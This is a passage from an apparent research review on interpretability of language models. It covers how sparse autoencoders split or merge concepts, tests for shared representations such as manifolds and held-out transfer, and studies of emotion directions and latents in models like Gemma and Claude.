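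The test used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches at every larger size. For each level in hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, one of the two largest SAEs gave the best recovery. Some parent concepts became harder to find as the SAE grew and then easier again.

These results make it risky to infer from two SAEs that a concept has permanently disappeared. They don't contradict Dorrell's argument that a very wide dictionary has a separate latent for every distinct direction, because the theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg concerns dictionaries smaller than the true set of features. Embedding models also differ from the language models in which researchers have looked for concepts of people, so the same test is worth repeating on those language models.

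### Changing the objective

If a general latent is missing because the objective penalizes it, an objective that protects general latents should bring it back. The best-known attempt is the *Matryoshka SAE* of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first few latents, then a longer stretch of the list, and finally all of them:

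$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b^{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the sizes of the nested dictionaries, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. A small extra term keeps latents from falling out of use. The early latents take part in every reconstruction, including those without the more specific latents, so the loss is lowest when the early latents represent common, general content.

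The example of Marie Curie shows how this discourages absorption. Let the smallest dictionary contain only the person latent, with direction $g$, and the full one also the Marie Curie latent. If absorption of degree $\delta$ reduces the person latent's activity on her name to $1-\delta$, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $g+s$ as $(1-\delta)g$, with a squared error of $1+\delta^2$. Absorption therefore adds $p_{11}\delta^2$ to the expected error, where $p_{11}$ is the share of activations that mention her. It still saves $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ on a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions. The sum of the two is lowest at

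$$\delta = \lambda/2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the person latent fires at 0.95 on "Marie Curie". Under the ordinary objective, it would not fire at all.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where each child appears only with its parent. In the ordinary SAE, the parent's latent did not activate when a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it did, and the decoder directions matched the true features with little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had a much lower absorption rate and less similar decoder directions, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. It was also better at detecting concepts and removing chosen ones. Its performance on such tasks often stayed steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse.

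If changing the objective restores general latents in the same language model, that is good evidence that the ordinary objective had suppressed them. But the size of the improvement depends on how researchers train and score the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on their benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings, the Matryoshka SAE came last, with an average best similarity to the true features of 0.31, against 0.64 for the leader. The nested dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In the Marie Curie example, if she appears in 5% of activations and other people in 20%, the one-latent dictionary on its own would reconstruct best with the person latent tilted about 13 degrees towards her.

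Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE more directly in *Tree SAE*. They assign child latents to a parent and let a child fire only when its parent does. During training, unused children are periodically moved to parents that need more help with reconstruction. They report that their SAE matches or beats earlier designs on splitting and absorption, and finds many more coherent parent-child pairs.

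Their work also exposes a weakness in comparing when latents fire, the test by which Alcatraz looked like a part of San Francisco. One latent fired mainly on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". By the firing test, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was its child, because the time latent was weakly active on those words too. Another latent was active on about 20% of all tokens with no clear meaning, which made it a parent of almost anything. To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe for the child's concept and compute

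$$S = \min\left(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d^*$ is the probe's direction and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. Both have to point towards the child's concept for the score to be high. If the probe for "nurse" gives an equal mix of a person direction and a specific one, a true person latent has a similarity of 0.71 with it, while an unrelated latent that happens to fire on the same tokens has a similarity near zero.

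Another approach penalizes fragments without prescribing a tree. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, look at each latent's activity across a whole batch of examples. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in 100 examples. One latent can cover all of them, or two latents with the same direction can cover 50 each. The ordinary penalty is 100 in both cases, and both use one latent per example. But if $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activity over the batch, the sum of the lengths of these lists differs:

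$$\lVert Z_1\rVert = \sqrt{100} = 10 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \lVert Z_1\rVert + \lVert Z_2\rVert = 2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$$

C2R adds a penalty of this kind, so splitting the concept increases the training loss. To avoid merging unrelated latents, it pairs each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and weights the penalty by the square of their similarity. The theory guarantees an effect on absorption only if the strengths of the features involved meet a certain condition. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. Because of the weighting, the penalty would hardly affect an absorbing latent with a similarity of only 0.12 to the general one, since its weight would be about 0.014.

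In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling select latents by their effect on the language model's predictions, which neither nesting nor a penalty on fragments takes into account. They developed the method because Matryoshka latents remain redundant and vary between training runs. After training a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they estimate how strongly each early latent affects the prediction of the next token. They keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total effect, then train again with its encoder templates fixed. After seven rounds, the core contained 197 latents in a dictionary of about 65,000. Finding a "person" latent in such a core would be better evidence for a unified concept than finding one elsewhere in a Matryoshka SAE, although the estimate only locally approximates the effect of removing the latent.

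Researchers can also avoid dictionaries of activations by using *parameter decomposition*, which Shi and colleagues describe as splitting the model's trained weights into components. They could test this method by allowing it more and more components and counting how many it uses. If the number levels off, the limit probably comes from the network. If it keeps rising as more are allowed, as the number of San Francisco latents rose with the size of the SAE, the components may be as arbitrary as the latents. Even a stable number would not show whether one of the components serves as a general concept of a person.

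### When a general latent comes back

A training objective can produce a general latent for a concept that the model lacks. This could happen with the model that represents relatives and customers by two directions at right angles. Suppose each group appears alone in 10% of activations, and both appear together in 1%. If the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has one latent, a latent for relatives alone leaves an average error of 0.11, while a latent halfway between the two directions leaves 0.10. Training therefore favours the halfway latent, which would fire on both relatives and customers. A researcher who read its examples would reasonably label it "person".

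A Tree SAE has the same problem, since it can assign children to a parent whether or not the model organizes them that way. C2R could merge two latents that have similar directions but different functions, such as separate latents for a patient's pain and a reader's sympathy. In each case the researcher has to check whether the recovered latent does anything in the model. For example, a latent for a shared person direction should fire on refugees even if the SAE's training data never mentioned them, but there is no particular reason to expect this of the halfway latent if the model represents refugees by a third direction at right angles to the others.

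Showing that the training objective can create fragments doesn't prove that it created the ones we observe. The model might have a scattered representation, and the SAE might have split it further. But the demonstrations do make fragments weaker evidence of a scattered concept. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a wide ordinary SAE fragments "person" in 95% of models with a unified concept and 99% of models with a scattered one. Someone who began with even odds and then saw fragments should raise the probability of a scattered concept only to about 51%.

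Failing to find a general latent is stronger evidence of a scattered concept when the training objective favours general latents. Suppose a Matryoshka SAE finds a general "person" latent in 90% of models with a unified concept and, because of hedging, in 60% of models with a scattered one. If it finds no such latent, the probability of a scattered concept rises from 50% to 80%, but if it finds one, the probability falls only to 40%. The real rates are unknown, but researchers could estimate them by building artificial models of both kinds and training the same SAEs on each.

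## Testing whether the fragments share one representation in the model

Since an SAE can miss a general concept or invent one, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on any single latent. They can study the subspace that a group of latents spans, and change the model's activations in that subspace to see how this affects its behaviour.

### Many latents on one curve

A feature manifold is the clearest case of separate latents belonging to one representation, because each latent covers a different part of the same curve or surface.

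Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. This requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, the researchers found ten that respond to this count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The latents were hard to recognize as a family from their examples alone, which all seemed vaguely about line breaks.

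The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. At most counts two neighbouring latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them, so ten latents can reconstruct all 150 positions closely. The model also uses this curve. Removing its subspace did much more damage than removing a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, setting only these six dimensions to their average values for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

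Days and months give a similar result. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it can't be divided into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. They grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, then plotted the activations reconstructed from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order in the plot for one group, and months and years did the same in the plots for other groups.

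Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried the plane they had found using the SAE's latents in Mistral. The model then scored the intended answer 2.01 higher than the original one, compared with 2.58 higher for a plane fitted directly to the days. The researchers had therefore used several latents to find one representation that the model uses.

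The points between the days on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate states instead. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than halfway between the two days. If a model places nurses, children and soldiers on one surface, the points between them could also be meaningless.

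### How many latents one manifold can take up

A large SAE could use many latents to represent a single manifold, leaving fewer for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents. Each new latent covered a smaller arc and fired less often.

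Their model of this trade-off assumes that the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of different features $D$ that an SAE with $N$ latents finds grows as

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. Both values are plausible. The firing frequencies of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, and the researchers measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

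Real SAEs may not behave this badly. When the strength of the artificial features also varied, as it does in language models, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, few latents had nearly identical neighbours, although one would expect many to have them if many latents covered one small manifold. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Some latents did split, though. Three covered about the same range of counts, but one fired for lines of any width, another fired more on wide lines, and the third fired more near the end of a line.

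### Finding the group

Researchers knew what to look for when they studied days and character counts. Deciding which latents belong together is harder when nobody knows the shape of the concept.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as colours, temperatures and years in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each concept's manifold over many partly redundant latents, whereas ideally a few latents would span the whole manifold and the same few would fire for every point on it. Among the latents for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, firing once every ten years. A researcher who read the examples of a last-digit latent might not guess that it helps to represent a date.

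Similar decoder directions are an unreliable sign that latents belong to the same manifold. Two latents that together span a plane can be at right angles, and latents for distant parts of a curve may have little in common. Bhalla and colleagues looked at when latents fire instead, using a model from physics:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is silent, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for the other latents. Latents that jointly reconstruct each point have positive couplings, while latents that cover separate stretches have negative ones. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

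The researchers tested this on the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperatures). The couplings separated the concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but decoder similarity did not. The test covered only nine latents, and Engels and colleagues found their circles through decoder similarity, so it makes sense to try both methods. Neither method shows that the model uses the group as a unit. Latents for nurses and refugees might exclude each other just because few texts mention both.

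### Different latents, same subspace

Two SAEs can also divide the same space differently. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and one SAE covers it with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another uses latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other SAE, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs represent the same plane.

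Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain why some latents fail to recur when only the random seed changes. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred in nearly every training run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar subspaces. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a simpler example, a linear autoencoder, in which every optimal solution uses the same subspace but the training procedure determines the directions within it.

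Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the subspace shared by the unstable latents of different runs has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions. That is far too large to represent one concept. A "person" latent that falls inside it could be related to almost anything, so the comparison has to be made one concept at a time.

Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that their decoder directions agreed only weakly, and their latents' activity on random text only slightly better. On inputs from a particular manifold alone, the patterns of activity agreed strongly. The SAEs had different latents but preserved the same arrangement of the days or colours. A similar test could give several SAEs the same sentences about many kinds of people and check whether they place the same kinds close together. Agreement would suggest that the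 arrangement comes from the language model, but not that it affects how the model treats someone.

### The transfer test

A *transfer test* checks whether a direction learned from some kinds of case also works in kinds that the researcher left out. For the concept of a person, it could run as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is present, for several kinds of people. Choose a behaviour that should depend on the difference.
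2. Set aside some kinds completely. They should differ substantially from the rest, since surgeons would be an easy test for a direction learned from nurses.
3. Learn a direction $v$ of length 1 from the remaining kinds, for example with a probe.
4. Check whether $v$ detects people in the kinds left out. Compare it with a direction learned from each of those kinds, which shows how well detection could work.
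5. Remove the person content along $v$ in every kind and measure the behaviour again. As a control, move the activation by the same distance in a random direction.
6. Repeat the test with different kinds left out.

In step 5, the researcher replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x\cdot v - c)\,v$$

where $c$ is the average reading along $v$ when no person is present. This changes the reading to a normal value for a text without people and leaves everything else in $x$ alone.

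Suppose a researcher compares prompts in which a shelf falls on someone with prompts in which it falls on a mannequin, and records whether the model recommends medical help. The researcher learns a direction from prompts about nurses and customers, leaves out refugees and coma patients, and uses 100 prompts for each kind of person. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. "Trained direction" means the one learned from nurses and customers, and "own direction" means one learned only from the kind of person in that row. Guessing would give 50% on detection.

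The first table favours a unified concept:

| Kind of person | Detection, trained direction | Detection, own direction | Recommends help after random change | After removing trained direction | After removing own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 97% | 98% | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| Customers | 96% | 97% | 92% | 32% | 30% |
| Refugees (left out) | 93% | 96% | 89% | 40% | 36% |
| Coma patients (left out) | 90% | 95% | 90% | 43% | 37% |

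The second favours a scattered one:

| Kind of person | Detection, trained direction | Detection, own direction | Recommends help after random change | After removing trained direction | After removing own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 97% | 98% | 93% | 51% | 31% |
| Customers | 96% | 97% | 92% | 50% | 30% |
| Refugees (left out) | 56% | 96% | 89% | 87% | 36% |
| Coma patients (left out) | 53% | 95% | 90% | 89% | 37% |

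One can summarize each table by comparing the effect of the trained direction in the two groups. In the first table, removing the direction lowers recommendations of help, relative to the random change, by an average of 60 points for nurses and customers and 48 points for refugees and coma patients, so the effect in the left-out kinds is 80% as large. In the second table, the effects are 42 and 1.5 points, so the effect in the left-out kinds is only about 4% as large. With 100 prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

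The last column matters most in the scattered case. Removing the refugees' own direction sharply reduces the recommendations, so this model does represent refugees and uses that representation, but it has little in common with the one for nurses and customers. If removing the refugees' own direction had no effect either, the test might have missed whatever the model uses.

Real results will often fall between the two tables. An average effect 40% as large could mean that every kind has a shared part and a specific part, or that the representation is shared for refugees but not for coma patients. Researchers should report the effect for each kind as well as the average.

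### Why finding a direction proves little

Averaging labelled examples always produces a direction, even if the model has no general concept. Suppose a model represents ten kinds of people by ten directions $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ of length 1, all at right angles, with nothing in common. Averaging them and rescaling the result to length 1 gives

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\sum_{k=1}^{10} u_k, \qquad u_k \cdot v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

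Each of the ten kinds has a reading of 0.32 along $v$, and text without people has a reading of 0. If there is little noise, $v$ detects all ten kinds almost perfectly, and a researcher could easily call it the model's "person direction". But $v$ misses an eleventh kind whose direction is at right angles to the others, because its reading is also 0. Testing on new sentences about the same ten kinds would not reveal this problem, but leaving one kind out when computing $v$ and then testing on it would.

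Successful steering doesn't show that the fragments share one representation either. Adding $v$ activates all ten representations a little, so it may change behaviour in all ten kinds. It may even work for the eleventh, because the added vector brings the other kinds' content with it. For example, a model might recommend help for a coma patient only because the vector also suggests that a nurse is present. Removing a direction is a better test, since it can have a specific effect only if the model was already using something along that direction. But removal can miss a shared representation if the model has a backup copy elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with its average.

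A probe can read the time of day from small, systematic shifts around the circle of days, but the model doesn't use them. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes along a direction outside the plane of the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model does represent the time of day, but along that other direction. GPT-2 gives another reason for caution, since it has a circle of days but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

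### Why transfer can fail in a unified model

Surface differences between datasets can make a shared direction look as if it doesn't transfer. Suppose the sentences about nurses come from news stories, where the reading is 1 for texts with people and 0 for texts without them. The probe's threshold will be about 0.5. If the sentences about refugees come from legal documents, whose style lowers every reading by 0.6, the readings become 0.4 and −0.6. The probe then classifies every text as having no people and scores 50%, although the direction still separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking whether texts with people rank above texts without them, or by setting a new threshold for each dataset.

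Matched sentences, which differ only in the word being tested, are better still. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that ended in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted the points for all seven days together. Once they subtracted this common shift, the scatter of the points for each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. One could do the same with "nurse", "refugee" and "mannequin". Matching also guards against false positives. If all the people in a dataset have names and none of the objects do, a direction for names will transfer well to new kinds of people, so some of the mannequins should have names too.

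A single direction can also fail to transfer because the shared representation has several dimensions. Suppose a model places kinds of people around a circle, with nurses at 0 degrees, customers at 60 and refugees at 120. The average direction for nurses and customers is at 30 degrees, at right angles to the refugee direction, so refugees have a projection of zero onto it. But the directions for nurses and customers together span the whole plane, which includes the refugee direction. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with a subspace, and compare the effect of removing it with that of removing a random subspace of the same size, as Gurnee and colleagues did. A linear probe can fit well even when a subspace is needed. One probe predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model represents the count on a curve, not a line.

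A curve that fits some cases may fit others badly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's representation of character counts with an idealized helix. The $R^2$ was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. This could mean that the model represents long lines differently, or that its curve continues in a shape that the helix doesn't describe. To help tell which, researchers could change the activations for long lines and check whether the model then breaks those lines in different places.

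## Emotions, as separate latents and as general directions

Researchers have looked for concepts of emotions in language models more often than for concepts of people or welfare. Studies that use SAEs find several latents for each emotion, and in some models the latents for disgust and joy appear to divide these emotions into kinds. Studies that average a model's activations over many stories find one direction for each emotion, which responds in very different situations and affects what the model does. These findings could both be true of the same model, because a general direction and narrower latents can exist together.

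### Latents for six emotions

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, looked for latents that affect which emotion a model names. They collected 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotion, and put each one into a prompt that ends by asking which emotion the text implies. The model chose from anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. The researchers tested seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with SAEs for every layer.

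For each emotion, they took the latents most active at the end of the prompt, removed them one at a time, and measured how much the score of the emotion's word changed. They discarded latents that affected all six words about equally, then kept the smallest group that had nearly the full effect when removed together. This left an average of 251 latents per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. The averages below cover 11 combinations of model and SAE.

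| Emotion | Latents per model | Average effect of one latent on the word's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Fear depends on a few strong latents, while disgust depends on many weak ones. Disgust also shares latents with anger. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either, averaged 0.12 for disgust and anger, the highest for any pair of emotions. It reached 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B, which had 13 latents for anger and 38 for disgust, so about eight of the 13 anger latents were also disgust latents.

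Ablation and patching gave similar results. In Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers changed when an emotion's latents were removed from the earliest layers that contained them, but up to about 80% changed when they were removed from the last layers. Across the models, removal changed the most answers for fear and the fewest for disgust. In the patching experiment, Shu and colleagues copied the latents' activity from a text about one emotion into a text about another. Fear latents were the most likely to make the model answer with their own emotion word, and disgust latents were the least likely, often producing "anger" instead.

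The models represent disgust even though they identify it poorly. Shu and colleagues learned one multiplier for each selected latent, which can only strengthen or weaken existing activity. The multipliers raised the average F1 for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt instead, without editing the activations, raised it to 0.55. So at least part of the weakness lies in how the representation of disgust affects the models' output.

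The researchers checked whether the weaker latents were duplicates by clustering the patterns in which an emotion's latents fired and reading the strongest examples in each cluster. In Gemma 2 2B, one disgust cluster contained a spoiled pistachio and someone eating live worms, and another contained a soldier's cruelty and a man who avoided responsibility for his family's suffering. In some models, joy split into social or experiential joy and the joy of achievement. The sadness clusters mostly shared the theme of loss, such as bereavement and separation.

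The boundaries between the clusters are unclear. The cluster for social aversion includes someone spitting in a shopping centre, which is unpleasant both socially and as an experience, and the cluster for experiential joy includes winning a race after weeks of training. The clustering method returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding two groups is weak evidence that the model has two categories.

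Sadness fits a hierarchy with a shared parent fairly well. Disgust and joy fit one too, but they would also fit a scattered representation. Dorrell argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the latents could divide into bodily and social disgust even if the model also represents disgust in general. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to remove what the bodily latents have in common and see whether the model still recognizes disgust at cruelty.

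### What the SAE settings and selection rules contribute

The number of latents for an emotion depends heavily on how sparse the SAE is. Shu and colleagues used two SAEs of the same width at each layer of the Gemma 3 models, with sparsity settings called "small" and "big". These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B:

| | "Small" setting | "Big" setting |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for all six emotions | 161 | 518 |
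| Latents for fear | 20 | 103 |
| Average effect of one fear latent | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| Latents for disgust | 34 | 112 |
| Average effect of one disgust latent | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Fear is the most concentrated of the six emotions with the "small" setting, but its latents have the weakest average effect with the "big" setting. Both settings use the same language model, so this contrast must be an artifact of the dictionary. The result for disgust is more robust, since its latents had the weakest average effect in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and SAE.

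Shu and colleagues used only SAEs with about 16,000 latents for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama, and they note that wider ones might divide emotions more finely. Because they tested roughly one width, their results cannot show whether a broader disgust latent would appear in a smaller or larger SAE.

The selection rule also excluded any latent for emotion in general, because it discarded latents that affected all six words about equally. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) found that such general content can be strong. In Gemma 3 1B, Glover identified 310 latents that fired on eight emotional texts and hardly at all on eight neutral ones. Adding the full pattern for any one emotion to the model's activations produced the same output, because content common to all the emotions dominated. Different emotions had different effects only after Glover kept just the 50 most distinctive latents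 for each experience. Eight texts are a very small sample, but the result favours a hierarchy in which individual emotions share a general part.

Speech models provide another example of an emotion spread over several latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the part of a speech generator that works like a language model. They held the words and the speaker fixed, changed the emotion, and chose the six latents that became active most consistently. One emotion latent raised the pitch of the voice by about 23 hertz and made it louder.

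Du and colleagues conclude that several latents encode an emotion, and no single global direction does. Their steering experiment does not separate these possibilities. It adds

$$\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{6} d_j$$

to every activation, where $d_j$ are the six decoder directions and $\alpha$ is the strength. That sum is itself one fixed direction. It worked about as well as the difference between the average emotional and the average neutral activation: on a score for similarity to real angry speech, the six latents reached 0.912 and the average difference 0.910. Six random latents reached 0.892, so this score is not very discriminating. Human listeners separated them better, rating emotional accuracy at 3.22 out of 5 for the chosen latents, 3.10 for the average difference and 1.82 for the random latents.

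### One vector for each of 171 emotions

The best evidence for general directions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They recorded the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and averaged them. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

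$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}$$

They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, because those directions can carry unrelated information such as style. Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the emotions share, so these vectors, like the latents of Shu and colleagues, do not represent emotion in general.

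Averaging produces a vector even if the model has no general concept of fear, so the vectors need testing on other material. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve user messages, each describing a situation without naming the emotion. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, the user hears someone breaking in and their phone is almost dead. The model's activations generally matched the vector for the intended emotion. The vector for "loving" was active in all twelve, which the researchers link to the model's tendency to give empathetic replies.

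A more demanding test varies only the dose in a message from a user who feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In early layers, the vectors showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at the higher dose, even though the user sounded happy. A detector of frightening words could not produce this difference, because only the number changed.

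The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They asked it to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. For example, being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description correlated with the activity's Elo score at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

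They then added a vector to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against another would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the average change in score correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

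Adding a vector to the words for an activity may change how the model understands the activity as well as how much it favours it, but one vector had the predicted average effect across many kinds of activity. Steering alone cannot establish a shared representation. The dose test and the messages without emotion words add support, because in them the vectors detect an emotion that the model has inferred on its own. Together the results favour a shared representation of each emotion over a scattered one. Direct proof would require the removal step of the transfer test, using a vector built without some kinds of situation.

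Another probe in the same study shows why testing on held-out examples is not enough. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to detect a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else, so they trained a probe to classify 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. It was right 39–83% of the time on held-out examples, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages from natural documents that activated it most had little recognizable emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

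### What the arrangement of the vectors adds

Similar emotions have similar vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the vectors for opposites such as joy and sadness point in opposing directions. The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most corresponds to *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is, and correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The next direction corresponds to *arousal*, or how intense an emotion is, and correlates with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. Psychologists have long used these two dimensions to describe human emotions.

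This arrangement resembles a feature manifold, with emotions varying by degree instead of falling into separate categories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B before assistant training and found groups with soft boundaries, with about a third of the group assignments changing when the clustering started from a different random seed. But the two main directions, pleasantness and intensity, account for only about 40% of the variation among the vectors, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the emotions.

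The replication also shows that a list of emotions can easily exaggerate fragmentation. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, and those for "afraid" and "terrified" 0.933. A dictionary with a latent for each word would look finely divided, even though about 97% of the squared length of the "afraid" vector lies along the "scared" vector.

The arrangement is weaker evidence than it may seem for a concept that the model uses. Hollowell repeated the procedure on the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The similarity of "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.96, and the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the model. Much of the arrangement therefore comes from which words appear in which stories. Sofroniew and colleagues expected something like this, and treat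 the geometry as a sanity check. Arousal was an exception, with a correlation of 0.18 in the fixed vectors and 0.67 in the later layer. But that result depended on using all 171 emotions and measuring late in the model, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

The direction most related to valence can also change between layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found this in two smaller open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The best correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83. With one set of stories, the correlation in Gemma fell almost to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. If a "pleasantness" direction from one layer fails in another, that doesn't show that the model has two concepts of pleasantness.

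Van der Ben and colleagues also swapped the stories. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus, but it reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma. The text used to find a general direction can therefore affect how strong it looks, much as an SAE's settings can for latents.

### Whose emotion the model represents

Some emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 depend on who is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. For each speaker's turns, they built separate vectors for the human's emotions and the assistant's.

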